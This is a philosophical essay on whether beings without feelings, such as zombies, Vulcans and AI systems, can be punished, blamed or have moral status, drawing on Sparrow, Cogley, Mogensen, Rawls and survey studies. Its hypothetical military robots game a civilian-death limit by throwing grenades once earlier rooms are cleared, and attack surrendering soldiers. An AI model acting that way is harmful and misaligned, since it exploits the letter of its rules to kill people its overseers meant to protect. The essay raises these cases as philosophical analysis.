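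Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve punishment even if it does no further good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) illustrates the appeal of this view with a rapist who has become too ill to commit another violent crime. A judge could secretly send him to a tropical island, as long as he regularly visits a prison there to be filmed in prison clothes. The videos would deter other people while he enjoyed himself. Many people think this would be unjust, even if nobody ever found out.

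Retributivists disagree about what the man on the island has escaped. Many would say he deserves to suffer. Others say wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty, to lose their liberty or to have their lives go less well. Losing one's liberty, unlike suffering or guilt, is not a feeling.

Theorists of punishment disagree about whether a punishment's severity depends on how the person experiences it, which matters when a prisoner doesn't mind prison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Kolber argues that retributive punishment must be unpleasant for the person who undergoes it, and that its severity depends partly on how unpleasant they find it. This would seem to imply harsher treatment for people who cope well with prison. Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth reply that a punishment is severe because it interferes with interests that people generally share, such as privacy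 and freedom of movement.

Hanna considers a similar question using the example of a judge who doesn't want to harm a thief, and so sentences him to community service that he would have been inclined to do anyway. Hanna concludes that the judge hasn't punished him. Wringe, in *Punishment, Jesters and Judges*, replies that the thief has still lost some of his liberty, which arguably leaves him worse off even if he enjoys the work. On Wringe's account, punishment must be harsh only in the sense that a typical individual of the same kind would find it burdensome. This seems right for human beings, since a prisoner who is content in prison is still being punished.

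Wringe's account is harder to apply to beings that are all contented. Suppose a Vulcan scientist fakes its results and a court sends it to prison for ten years. Neither it nor any other Vulcan would ever be miserable there. But it loses ten years of the work it considered most worth doing, and knows why. It would be odd to deny that this is a hardship, so premise 3 looks doubtful.

A zombie scientist would lose ten years of work too. Whether that would be a hardship for the zombie depends on whether a being can be better or worse off because of aims it doesn't feel. Sentientists deny this, while desire theorists may accept it. The argument from punishability therefore can't settle much by itself, because whether people accept premise 3 will depend on what they already believe about welfare.

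Deterrence requires even less. The man on the island can deter others without undergoing any hardship, as long as they think he is suffering. To deter the offender as well, a threat must affect the offender's plans. *Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, argues that a machine without feelings can meet this condition because its users can threaten to frustrate its goals. Suppose a military robot has orders to clear a house of armed fighters, and knows that killing any unarmed person brings a 90 per cent chance that a reviewer will declare the mission a failure. It will then kill an unarmed person only if it thinks its chance of success would otherwise be below 10 per cent.

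But a robot can respond to a threat without understanding what is wrong with killing. In another of the paper's examples, a robot's orders allow it to kill no more than three civilians while it clears four rooms, each with three civilians inside. If it clears the first three rooms without killing anyone, it can throw grenades into the last without exceeding its limit. It treats civilian deaths within that limit as acceptable, much as a rich driver might treat parking tickets. We can deter such a machine, but this gives us no reason to think it deserves condemnation.

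Reform doesn't obviously require suffering either. *Punishing Robots* says that rehabilitating a machine means reprogramming or retraining it. But if surgeons could remove a burglar's wish to steal while he slept, they would have changed him without punishing him. Punishment presumably reforms someone only if it gets them to recognise that they did wrong and to act differently for that reason. People usually feel guilty when this happens, but that doesn't settle whether they must.

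Communicative theories make the greatest demands on the offender's understanding. Antony Duff thinks that punishment should convey the censure a crime deserves and try to persuade the offender to repent, reform and make amends. He compares it to a secular penance, in which hardship helps offenders concentrate on what they did and lets them apologise to those they wronged. Offenders must therefore be able to understand censure. If real repentance has to hurt, they must also be able to feel remorse, though courts punish many people who never feel it.

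| Theory | Purpose of punishment | What the offender must be capable of |
|---|---|---|
| Retributive, if wrongdoers deserve to suffer | To make them suffer as much as they deserve | Feeling bad |
| Retributive, if wrongdoers deserve a loss | To take away something that matters to their welfare | Having interests, whether or not they feel the loss |
| Communicative | To convey censure and encourage repentance | Understanding censure, and perhaps feeling remorse |
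| Deterrent | To discourage crime | Having aims and foreseeing that a crime could frustrate them |
| Reformative | To change how the offender behaves | Recognising a mistake and acting differently |

Only the first theory plainly requires sentience. Sparrow can still rely on it, but he would have to show that it is better than the others.

### Why hurting a dog is not enough

If a man smacks his dog for eating the roast, the dog suffers and may learn to keep away from the table, but it can't understand the smack as condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that retributivists have to ask whether a being can be responsible for wrongdoing and whether it can see punishment as more than rough treatment. Animals and small children may lack both capacities. Medieval courts executed pigs for murder, and the pigs no doubt suffered, but few people now would say they deserved it.

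Sparrow similarly thinks it would be inappropriate to punish child soldiers. They can suffer as much as adults, but he argues that they don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do, and so can't understand the connection between the punishment and the crime. He therefore thinks punishment requires understanding as well as the capacity to suffer.

A zombie, by contrast, could follow the trial, admit that the verdict was correct and explain why its crime was worse than someone else's, but it could not suffer. It seems much closer to being a moral agent than the dog does. We can also decide that the dog isn't responsible for eating the roast without asking whether it can suffer. This suggests that we normally decide whether someone is responsible before we decide whether and how to punish them.

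### Cogley's robot

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023), Cogley argues that robots that cannot feel pain could still deserve blame. In his more detailed version of Sparrow's example, a robot intentionally attacks soldiers who have laid down their arms because it knows that other enemy soldiers recently pretended to surrender and then opened fire. Cogley supposes that the robot is capable of "machine guilt", a state in which it registers that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then changes how it judges such acts. He thinks engineers would need to build in something like this, because the robot will sometimes make mistakes and must be able to learn from criticism.

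Cogley says that people deserve blame when blame can serve its functions. One function is to judge that an act was wrong, and the robot's act was wrong. Another is to tell wrongdoers this so that they acknowledge their fault, and the robot could acknowledge its fault. Bernáth would object that people who blame someone also want them to feel remorse. If this desire is essential to blame, Cogley has left out the part that his robot can't satisfy.

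His robots have moral abilities only in the kind of situation they are built for, and he says they lack full moral agency. So even if they could deserve blame for an attack, they would not be clear counterexamples to the claim that full moral agents must be sentient.

Cogley grants that treatment that doesn't harm anyone is not, strictly speaking, punishment. But he thinks we could have good reasons to treat a robot in a similar way, such as by disabling it to express condemnation. This could teach other robots what not to do, help restore trust, and show the enemy that their soldiers' lives matter. In his view, we may need to make human offenders feel the pain of guilt so that they improve, but a robot could improve without it. He thinks that if the only thing missing is the enjoyment of hurting someone, we are better off without that enjoyment.

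This is a little unfair to retributivists. Robert Nozick distinguished pleasure in another person's suffering from pleasure at justice being done, and people who would hate to watch the rapist suffer can still think he should not be on the island. Cogley makes a good case that punishing robots could be useful, but a retributivist thinks punishment can be right even when it isn't useful.

Cogley's substitute might also have little point. He acknowledges that engineers could design the robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Disabling it would then teach it nothing more, and destroying it would prevent it from learning at all. But punishing a woman who sincerely repents the moment she has committed a crime may do her no good either, and nobody infers from this that she isn't a moral agent.

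### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher cites evidence that people who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots take over more work, they will cause more harm, but Danaher expects that often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment for it. He calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. A gap in compensation is easier to fill, because the law can make a company pay even if it was not at fault, or set up an insurance fund, but a fund can't fill the retribution gap because it can't deserve punishment.

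Danaher doubts that robots have the beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons that culpability requires, so his argument doesn't depend on whether they can suffer. On this view, a robot that could feel pain but had no idea what it was doing would still not be an appropriate target for punishment.

He also admits that in these cases no wrongdoer escapes a punishment they deserve. The gap is between what people want and what would be just, and one danger is that people will look for a scapegoat. They might punish the robot, much as Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher worries that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserve. Punishing a robot may not satisfy people for long, though, since Eng and Yam report in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of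 Harm* that punishing machines gives people less of a sense of justice than punishing humans.

The retribution gap is a reason to be careful about whom we punish, but it gives little support to premise 1. If a robot met the conditions for responsibility, it would not be innocent just because punishing it left victims unsatisfied.

### Fining and dissolving companies

Courts already punish companies, which presumably feel nothing. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote several theorists who use this fact to argue that robots could be punishable too. Lawrence Solum, for example, points out that companies can be criminally liable although they aren't human beings. Samir Chopra and Lawrence White add that companies take the punishment of other companies very seriously.

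If Björnsson and Hess are right that a company like Acme has commitments of its own, a large fine frustrates those commitments by leaving Acme less money to pursue them. Acme can also understand the fine as condemnation, at least through its directors. So a fine meets the conditions of most theories in the table, though not of the theory that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Dissolving the company is less clearly a punishment. It resembles a death penalty only if it is bad for the company to stop existing, and otherwise it is more like switching off a dangerous machine.

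As with corporate guilt, though, it is hard to separate the company from the people in it. A fine costs the shareholders money, and innocent employees may lose their jobs because of it. Danaher notes that after the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not content with fining or dissolving companies. Perhaps they thought a company can't really be punished, but they may simply have thought guilty people were getting away with it.

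We could test this with a company whose crime was nobody's personal fault, like the one that reopened its plant against the judgment of every director. If people still felt a crippling fine was not enough, that would probably be because nobody had suffered for the crime. If the fine satisfied them, they would apparently accept punishment without suffering. But a defender of premise 3 could say they were satisfied only because they thought of the company as if it were a person.

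### Blameworthy but not punishable

Suppose someone slips an accountant a drug that permanently removes her capacity to feel bad. A year later she steals from her clients, knowing that this is wrong and will ruin them. If punishment has to hurt, nobody can punish her, but it is very hard to believe that the drug has also made her innocent.

Sparrow could compare the accountant to the murderer who escapes, but the murderer can still suffer, whereas the accountant has lost that capacity, which Sparrow thinks responsible agents need. Véliz might say that the accountant still understands what she did to her clients because she remembers what suffering is like. That may be true, but then she is a moral agent because she understands what she did, not because she can be punished.

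People can also reject punishment without denying that there are moral agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, abolitionists think legal punishment can't be justified, and some would replace it with mediation between victims and offenders. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard want the state to treat offenders as responsible for their crimes but to aim at rehabilitation instead of retribution. These views may be mistaken, but they don't seem self-contradictory, as they would be if responsibility simply meant deserving punishment.

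A defender of premise 1 could reply that responsible people must be able to deserve some kind of punishment, even if the state shouldn't impose it. But many wrongs seem to deserve only blame. If you promise to feed your neighbour's cat and then can't be bothered, your neighbour can reasonably tell you off, but hardly anyone would say you deserve punishment. We could count a telling-off as a very mild punishment. That would make premise 1 easier to accept but premise 2 harder, because people can tell off someone who doesn't suffer from it.

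If a being can't suffer, some responses to its wrongdoing are pointless. Keeping a zombie in a cold cell wouldn't make it miserable. But it could still make sense to demand an explanation from it, make it pay for the damage and stop it from flying aircraft. Sparrow says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A zombie pilot could tell them this, although many of them would surely want more.

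## How people link experience with blame and with moral status

Philosophers on both sides of these disputes often rely on what seems obvious to them. Madva can't see how anyone could wholeheartedly blame a zombie, and Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have asked larger groups of people similar questions about babies, robots, aliens and saints.

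### Thirteen characters

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys about thirteen characters. The characters included a baby, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. In each survey, people compared the characters two at a time on one question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities.

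The answers varied along two main dimensions. Characters rated high on hunger also tended to be rated high on fear, pain and pleasure, and the researchers called this dimension experience. They called the other dimension agency, and it included self-control, memory and planning. People rated adults high on both dimensions, the baby and the dog high only on experience, and God high only on agency.

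The researchers also asked participants which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused someone's death, and which they would find more painful to harm. Judgments about punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

The study gives weaker support than it seems to for Levy's view that responsibility doesn't depend on feeling, and for the sentientist view that moral status does. One of the capacities in the agency dimension was telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, which we would expect people to connect with deserving punishment. The question about harm was about how painful people would find it to cause the harm, so their answers may show whom they feel sorry for rather than whom they think they would wrong. When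 people chose which of two characters to save from destruction, their choices correlated with both dimensions.

Consciousness did not belong clearly to either dimension. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists how closely each capacity goes with each dimension, and the figures for consciousness are 0.71 for experience and 0.69 for agency. The researchers had asked which character was more capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", which combines something like phenomenal consciousness with something like access consciousness, so we can't tell which kind people connect with punishment.

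Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it was premature to conclude that people see minds along just two dimensions, experience and agency. In four studies they found three groups of capacities, related to the body, the heart and the mind, and each group included aspects of both experience and agency. This matters because philosophers have different feelings in mind when they discuss moral status and moral agency. A single dimension of experience puts hunger and pain together with pride and embarrassment. But a newborn's pain can give it moral status even if it never feels embarrassed, and a follower of Strawson thinks guilt matters much more to moral agency than hunger does.

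### Saints and pain pills

An ordinary adult can both wrong others and be wronged, but people may find it hard to see the same person in both ways. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) suggest that people think of a wrong as something one person does to another, and then tend to keep seeing each person in the same role. They tested this in a series of studies.

In one study, 69 people imagined that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cut Roger's leg. They held Sam less responsible if he was five than if he was 25, and they thought Roger felt more pain if he was five. In another, 38 people rated fourteen individuals, including Hitler, Mother Teresa, Britney Spears and an orphan. The more blame or praise they thought someone deserved for their life, the less they thought stepping on broken glass would hurt that person (a correlation of −0.67).

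Hitler and an orphan differ in many ways, so Gray and Wegner also compared two men who were alike except in one respect. Fifty people read that Jeffrey had led a walkout to defend his company's environmental policies and that Michael had followed him. They thought Michael would feel more pain if hot coffee spilled on both men. Another 78 people read that the two men had stolen a car together and that Michael was born more sensitive to pain than Jeffrey. They held Jeffrey slightly more responsible, averaging 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7 on which 4 meant they couldn't decide.

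In one study, people imagined pills that cause a few minutes of pain and divided three of them between the members of various pairs. They gave the most to the serial killer Ted Bundy, but they also gave more to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher and a radiology technician. One participant explained that the Dalai Lama could presumably cope with the pain after everything he had done.

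However, people can think that someone feels less pain without thinking that they matter less. Gray and Wegner had reminded the participants that some people may be more sensitive to pain than others. Someone who gives the pills to whoever will suffer least from them may well be counting everyone's pain equally. Participants may also have thought that the Dalai Lama would volunteer.

People may not have taken the questions about feeling literally either. In one study, participants rated how far they agreed that a man could feel pain and pleasure. One group gave an ordinary young man an average of 4.28 out of 7, and another gave a man with a severe intellectual disability 5.83. Hardly anyone can have doubted that the ordinary man could feel pain, so participants were probably rating how sensitive they thought he was.

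*The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection* (Phelan and Waytz 2012) reports that Adam Arico has challenged the research on typecasting. But even if Gray and Wegner are right, typecasting is a matter of degree, so it gives us no reason to think that people deny moral status to those they regard as moral agents.

### A machine finds a wallet

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, studied what people think about zombies by asking 179 adults to imagine future machines that look, talk and act just like humans. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the machines do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!". One machine, Sal, notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it.

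Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 if he was conscious and 2.97 if he wasn't, and whether he returned the wallet or stole it made no difference. Answers about whether he was morally responsible and deserved praise or blame followed much the same pattern.

This fits Madva's view that zombies can't be responsible, but it may also fit Levy's. The non-conscious machine does not consciously deliberate, and some participants may have taken this to mean that it didn't think about what it was doing. If so, they excused it because it seemed to lack access consciousness.

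The remark about colours could have misled people in a similar way. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people readily said that a simple robot saw red but denied that it felt pain. Perhaps they took "seeing" to mean something like detecting. If so, people who are told that a machine can't see colours might think it lacks information as well as experience. A better test would be to tell them that the machine detects colours and thinks carefully about what to do, but feels nothing.

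Of the 94 participants who answered the question about the non-conscious version of the machine, 26 also did not agree that it made sense to suppose it behaved just like a human. Another of Shepherd's experiments suggests that people who can't make sense of a case sometimes change it without noticing. In it, 166 adults read about Jim, who, like Block's patients, sees nothing on one side but can guess what is there. Larry creeps up on Jim and sneers, and Jim punches him. Of the 99 people who read that Jim was not consciously aware of Larry, 40 still said Jim was aware that he was punching Larry.

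Shepherd therefore tried a clearer case with 144 more people, in which Jim punches Larry with a hand that he can't consciously control. In both experiments, some participants read that Jim was proud of being violent and others that he was a committed pacifist. These were the average levels of agreement that Jim or Sal acted of his own free will:

| | With consciousness | Without consciousness |
|---|---|---|
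| Violent Jim, aware or unaware of Larry | 5.64 | 4.17 |
| Peaceful Jim, aware or unaware of Larry | 5.06 | 4.21 |
| Violent Jim, with or without conscious control of his hand | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Peaceful Jim, with or without conscious control of his hand | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| Sal the machine, with or without experiences | 4.98 | 2.97 |

Whether the punch expressed Jim's values made much less difference to people's answers than consciousness did, though real-self theorists would expect people to care about it a good deal. But when Jim could not control his hand, people still tended to blame him if he was violent (4.23) and not if he was peaceful (3.20). Shepherd suspects that a desire to blame the violent man biased their answers.

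Jim has experiences throughout, so the two experiments about him are more relevant to Levy's claim that responsibility requires awareness than to zombies. Only the wallet experiment involves a being that never feels anything.

### Monkeys and aliens

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argue that people judge a being's moral status by two independent cues: its capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and the complexity of its thinking and way of life. In their studies, which Theriault and Young (2014) describe in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, people judged whether it would be acceptable for humans to perform lethal experiments on various beings.

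When the victims were monkeys, people were influenced by whether the monkeys could feel but not by how complex their minds were. When the victims were a newly discovered race of aliens, people objected more if the aliens had complex minds, and it made no difference whether the aliens could feel. When the victim was a single alien, mental complexity also mattered, and the capacity to feel had a small effect.

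Aliens with complex minds but no pain or pleasure are similar to Vulcans, so the results suggest that many people share Chalmers's intuition. Anthony Jack and Philip Robbins, who think moral concern depends mainly on experience, object that the cases did not remove experience altogether. An alien that feels no pain or pleasure might still see its own planet and have conscious thoughts about it. This is a good objection to anyone who uses the results to argue that zombies have moral status. It doesn't help sentientists, who think neutral experiences are not enough for moral status.

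Sentientists could instead say, as Smithies does about Vulcans, that people confuse the imaginary beings with humans and forget that they can't feel. The 40 people who thought Jim was aware of punching Larry make this explanation more plausible. So does Jack and Robbins's evidence, reported by Phelan and Waytz, that the connection between consciousness and moral thinking runs in both directions. People may come to care about the aliens because of their civilisation, and then credit them with feelings that the story says they lack.

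Neither cue fully explains people's judgments about who matters. *Humans First* reports six studies with 2,217 participants, most of whom prioritized humans over animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Species seems to have influenced their judgments as well as mental capacities.

### Wanting to punish a machine

People can apparently think of something as an agent without thinking that it feels. Theriault and Young report a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which people found it natural to say that a company believes new stores will increase its revenue, but not that it feels depressed when they don't. However, students in Hong Kong were more willing than American students to say that groups have feelings. Calling a company depressed may sound odd partly because a company can't cry or lie awake at night.

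*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on whether people blame AI systems and want to punish them. People are often willing to blame an AI system for harm, though they usually blame a human more for the same act. Ungless and colleagues worry that victims may remain dissatisfied whether the law punishes the machine or the people behind it, which is close to Danaher's worry about a retribution gap.

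Lima and colleagues asked people about AI systems that cause harm in war and medicine. Participants held the systems moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish them. But most were unwilling to grant AI systems property or independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could only reform the system. They may have agreed with Sparrow that retribution requires suffering, or thought that the systems had nothing to lose.

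People sometimes try to get even with a machine. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. This resembles hitting a car that won't start more than a considered judgment that the computer deserved to lose out.

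When people want to punish machines, it is probably not because they think machines can suffer. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, found that people largely deny that silicon robots would have the sensations they attribute to living beings that behave the same way. This makes it puzzling that people hold AI systems even moderately responsible, since Shepherd's participants tended not to hold the non-conscious Sal responsible. But Shepherd told participants that Sal felt nothing, whereas someone reading about a mistake by a medical AI system may never ask whether it feels anything. They may also call the system responsible only because it caused the harm.

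Some measures of blame may also capture other attitudes, which makes the results harder to interpret. Ungless and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving car accident whose measure of blame included whether the engineer should be "punished" and whether the car should be "destroyed". You might want to destroy a dangerous car without blaming it, just as you might throw away a toaster that gives people shocks.

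### What philosophers can learn from surveys

Shepherd gives two reasons why philosophers should take ordinary views about responsibility seriously. First, philosophers often appeal to intuitions that they assume most people share, and researchers can use surveys to check whether they do. Second, philosophers who ignore how people ordinarily understand responsibility may end up with a theory of something else. But he doesn't think ordinary views determine which theory is true, because good arguments can outweigh them.

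The surveys may also help explain why intuitions about zombies conflict. If people treat both feeling and complex thought as signs that a being matters, a zombie has complex thought but lacks feeling. People who focus on its plans and friendships will be more inclined to protect it than people who focus on its lack of feeling. People may be torn about blame for a similar reason, since a zombie can plan a theft as carefully as anyone but can't feel guilty about it.

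Sytsma and Machery go further and suggest that philosophers have built whole traditions on the two cues, some emphasising pain and pleasure and others thought. This may be right as history, but it would not show that both cues are good guides to moral status. Theriault and Young give the example of a debate in Valladolid in 1550 and 1551 about whether Spain could rightfully enslave the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that they were uncivilised, and Bartolomé de las Casas replied that they had sophisticated languages, civilisations and laws. The debate was not about whether they could suffer, and Sepúlveda used the second cue, thought, to defend slavery.

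Levy could make a similar point about blame. He can accept that most people would not blame the non-conscious Sal for stealing a wallet, and still ask what good reason they have for excusing him if he knew what he was doing and could have left the wallet alone. Madva would answer that Sal can't feel guilty or care about the man he stole from. Another survey could show how many people agree with each of them, but not whether Sal's lack of feeling is a good reason to excuse him.

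## Can autonomy or personhood give moral status without feeling?

In the surveys about aliens, people objected to lethal experiments on beings with complex minds whether or not those beings could feel. Immanuel Kant would probably have sympathised with this view, since he thought that beings matter because they can reason and govern themselves. Many philosophers think the same capacities make something a moral agent, so if Kant was right, a moral agent might have moral status even if it never felt anything.

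### Kant on persons and things

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes persons from things. Things, which for him include animals, have "only a relative value as means", in the translation on SparkNotes. A spade, for example, is worth having only if somebody wants to dig. Rational beings are persons, or ends in themselves. They have what Kant calls dignity, a worth that doesn't depend on their usefulness to anyone.

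Kant thinks dignity requires freedom, not just skill at reasoning. *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1784 lecture in which he says that rational beings are ends in themselves because they have freedom, and that reason is merely a means. Freedom here means autonomy in a strict sense, the ability to act on moral principles that one gives oneself. So for Kant, a being with dignity is more or less a moral agent.

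The familiar objection is that newborns and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't act on principles. If only rational beings have dignity, we seem to owe these people nothing for their own sake. Choosing another mental ability doesn't solve the problem. Jeff Sebo argues in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) that some animals will meet whichever criteria we choose better than some humans do.

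The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes several replies. Philosophers can choose an attribute that more humans share, find a secondary reason to give full status to the humans who lack it, or stop basing status on individual attributes. Some Kantians have changed their view of what gives a being moral status. According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), Christine Korsgaard now bases it on sentience.

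The objection shows that rationality is not necessary for moral status, but it doesn't show that a rational being could lack moral status. A newborn could have moral status because it can suffer, and a Vulcan because it is autonomous.

Autonomy could be enough for moral status, but it may not be. Ordinary adults are autonomous and also have feelings, so we can't tell from them which of these gives them their status.

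### Artemis

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being can have moral status either because it has a welfare or because it is autonomous. His main example is Artemis, who could be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate judgments about what is worthwhile, and acts on them. She knows enough about the world to choose sensibly, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, but he supposes that she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. His argument goes roughly like this:

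1. A being like Artemis could be autonomous without ever feeling good or bad.
2. Nothing can be good or bad for a being that never feels good or bad.
3. So Artemis has no welfare.
4. Some of what we owe to autonomous beings does not depend on their welfare.
5. So we can wrong Artemis, although we can't benefit or harm her.

Véliz would reject premise 1, because she thinks that a being without feelings can't value anything. Mogensen replies to views of this kind that an action can make sense without feelings if the agent judges that it would do some good, and Artemis makes such judgments. Some philosophers think that emotions are judgments about value, but Mogensen points out that even they don't count every such judgment as an emotion. For example, you can calmly judge that a colleague has insulted you. So Artemis could make judgments about value without having emotions.

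Mogensen agrees with the sentientists on premise 2. He says most theories of welfare support it, including desire theories, if the relevant kind of wanting involves feeling good about the thing wanted. One reason to interpret desire theories this way is that people sometimes do their duty without feeling at all drawn to it, as when someone gives evidence against a friend. This seems to be a sacrifice, which would be odd if it were good for people to achieve whatever they set out to do.

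Mogensen also thinks nothing can be good for you if it leaves you cold. Stan, a lawyer in a big city, sincerely believes he would be better off in a small town near his family. But whenever he visits, he is glum and struggles to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him. This seems plausible, but Stan's gloom is evidence against his belief, whereas Artemis feels no gloom that could count against hers.

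Premise 2 is therefore open to doubt, but rejecting it doesn't help a sentientist. If things can be good or bad for Artemis, she presumably has moral status for that reason. If they can't, whether she has moral status depends on premise 4.

To support premise 4, Mogensen borrows a distinction from Warren Quinn. The morality of humanity is about promoting welfare, while the morality of respect is about letting rational beings run their own lives, even if they do it badly. Suppose you think your vegan housemate needs more protein, so you secretly add meat to her lentil stew in amounts too small for her to notice. Mogensen thinks this is wrong even if she avoids meat for moral reasons and not for her own good. He also points out that killing a depressed person seems no less wrong than killing a happy one, which is hard to explain if killing is wrong only because of the welfare the victim loses.

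A sentientist can reply that the housemate and the depressed person both have a welfare. Perhaps we owe respect only to beings that can feel good or bad, even if the respect we owe them doesn't depend on how good or bad they feel. Answering this requires a case in which the victim can't feel either, so Mogensen asks whether it would be acceptable to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry. He is inclined to agree with Chalmers that this would be monstrous. People who don't share Chalmers's intuition about Vulcans are unlikely to share this one.

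But Mogensen can explain a difference that Chalmers finds difficult to explain. He imagines an animal fixed to the sea bed whose only experience is a low, muffled tone. Like the Blob, it is conscious and never feels good or bad, but killing it seems far less serious than killing a Vulcan. This difference makes sense if Vulcans matter because they are autonomous, but would be puzzling if they mattered only because they are conscious.

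### Could a zombie be autonomous?

Artemis could be a Vulcan, with plenty of experiences that feel neither good nor bad, or a zombie, with no experiences at all. Mogensen is much less sure what to say about her if she is a zombie.

None of his conditions for autonomy mentions experience. If a zombie can meet them, and autonomy is enough for moral status, then zombies have moral status. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that autonomy gives status only to conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this would be a kind of prejudice, because interfering with one being would matter but interfering with another that governs itself equally well would not. Lee answers a similar charge by saying that nothing without consciousness clearly has interests. That reply is less useful here, because the duty in premise 4 doesn't depend on anyone's welfare.

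Another possibility is that autonomy requires consciousness. A mind could hardly act in light of all its reasons if its parts never shared information, so autonomy may require the kind of broadcasting that global workspace theory identifies with consciousness. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if its subject is aware of it in the right way. People need some awareness of their desires to reflect on them, so these theories may also imply that autonomous beings are conscious.

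Mogensen takes both arguments seriously but sees gaps in them. A mind might have a single, coherent point of view without having specialised parts that need to share information. And a thought about one's own desire may not be the kind of awareness that makes the desire conscious.

He finds an argument about rationality more promising. When you see snow in the garden, what the experience is like seems to be part of what justifies your belief that it has snowed. Block's patients, who guess what is in front of them without seeing it, don't seem justified in believing their guesses, even the correct ones. All of a zombie's beliefs about its surroundings would be like these guesses. If autonomy requires justified beliefs, a zombie would not be autonomous.

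However, a patient who learned that 99 of her last 100 guesses were right would surely be justified in trusting the next one, and a zombie could keep a similar record of how often its own beliefs were right. Mogensen could reply that the patient consciously hears her results, while the zombie would have to check its record using more unconscious perceptions. But some philosophers think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a zombie's perceptions are as reliable as ours. Mogensen suggests that these philosophers are talking about whether a belief is justified, whereas autonomy depends on whether the person is justified in holding it. This may be right, but the argument then depends on a disputed theory of rationality.

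### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a being with no experiences at all could be a person with the same basic standing as a human citizen. They have AI systems in mind, but they don't think any current system qualifies or that future ones will qualify by accident.

They start from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Rawls thought that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and philosophy, and he wanted principles of justice that all of them could accept. He therefore tried to say what a citizen is without relying on any disputed theory of what persons really are. On his political conception of the person, citizens are free and equal because they have two moral powers:

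- a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act on them out of genuine commitment
- a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

Rawls says that anyone who has both a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good is a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. A sense of justice is close to moral agency, because it involves acting for moral reasons, and the capacity for a conception of the good resembles autonomy.

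Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a being without feelings could plainly understand and apply principles of justice, but they find it harder to see how it could be committed to them rather than just behave as if it were. On their reading, Rawls required commitment because he worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and would stop if they became more powerful. They argue that a citizen is committed by virtue of being someone who would still act fairly if circumstances changed. They suggest testing this in a machine by checking whether it makes the same choices in the majority as in the minority.

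Véliz could object that a machine might be perfectly reliable without understanding why fairness matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would ask what felt understanding could add to the machine's ability to cooperate. They compare people who insist on felt understanding to people who insist on champagne when another sparkling wine is just as good. This is a fair question about cooperation, but knowing how the machine would behave may not be enough to tell us whether it is acting for moral reasons.

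Their example of a conception of the good that has nothing to do with how life feels is that of an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. The artist does have feelings, though, and a sceptic will say that nothing could be good for a being that has none, just as showing a profit isn't good for a spreadsheet. They reply that this objection relies on a disputed theory of welfare, which Rawls's conception can't include. In any case, they think citizens can make claims on society because they choose and revise their own aims, not because of how they feel. Rawls says that wanting something more intensely doesn't give a citizen a stronger claim to it.

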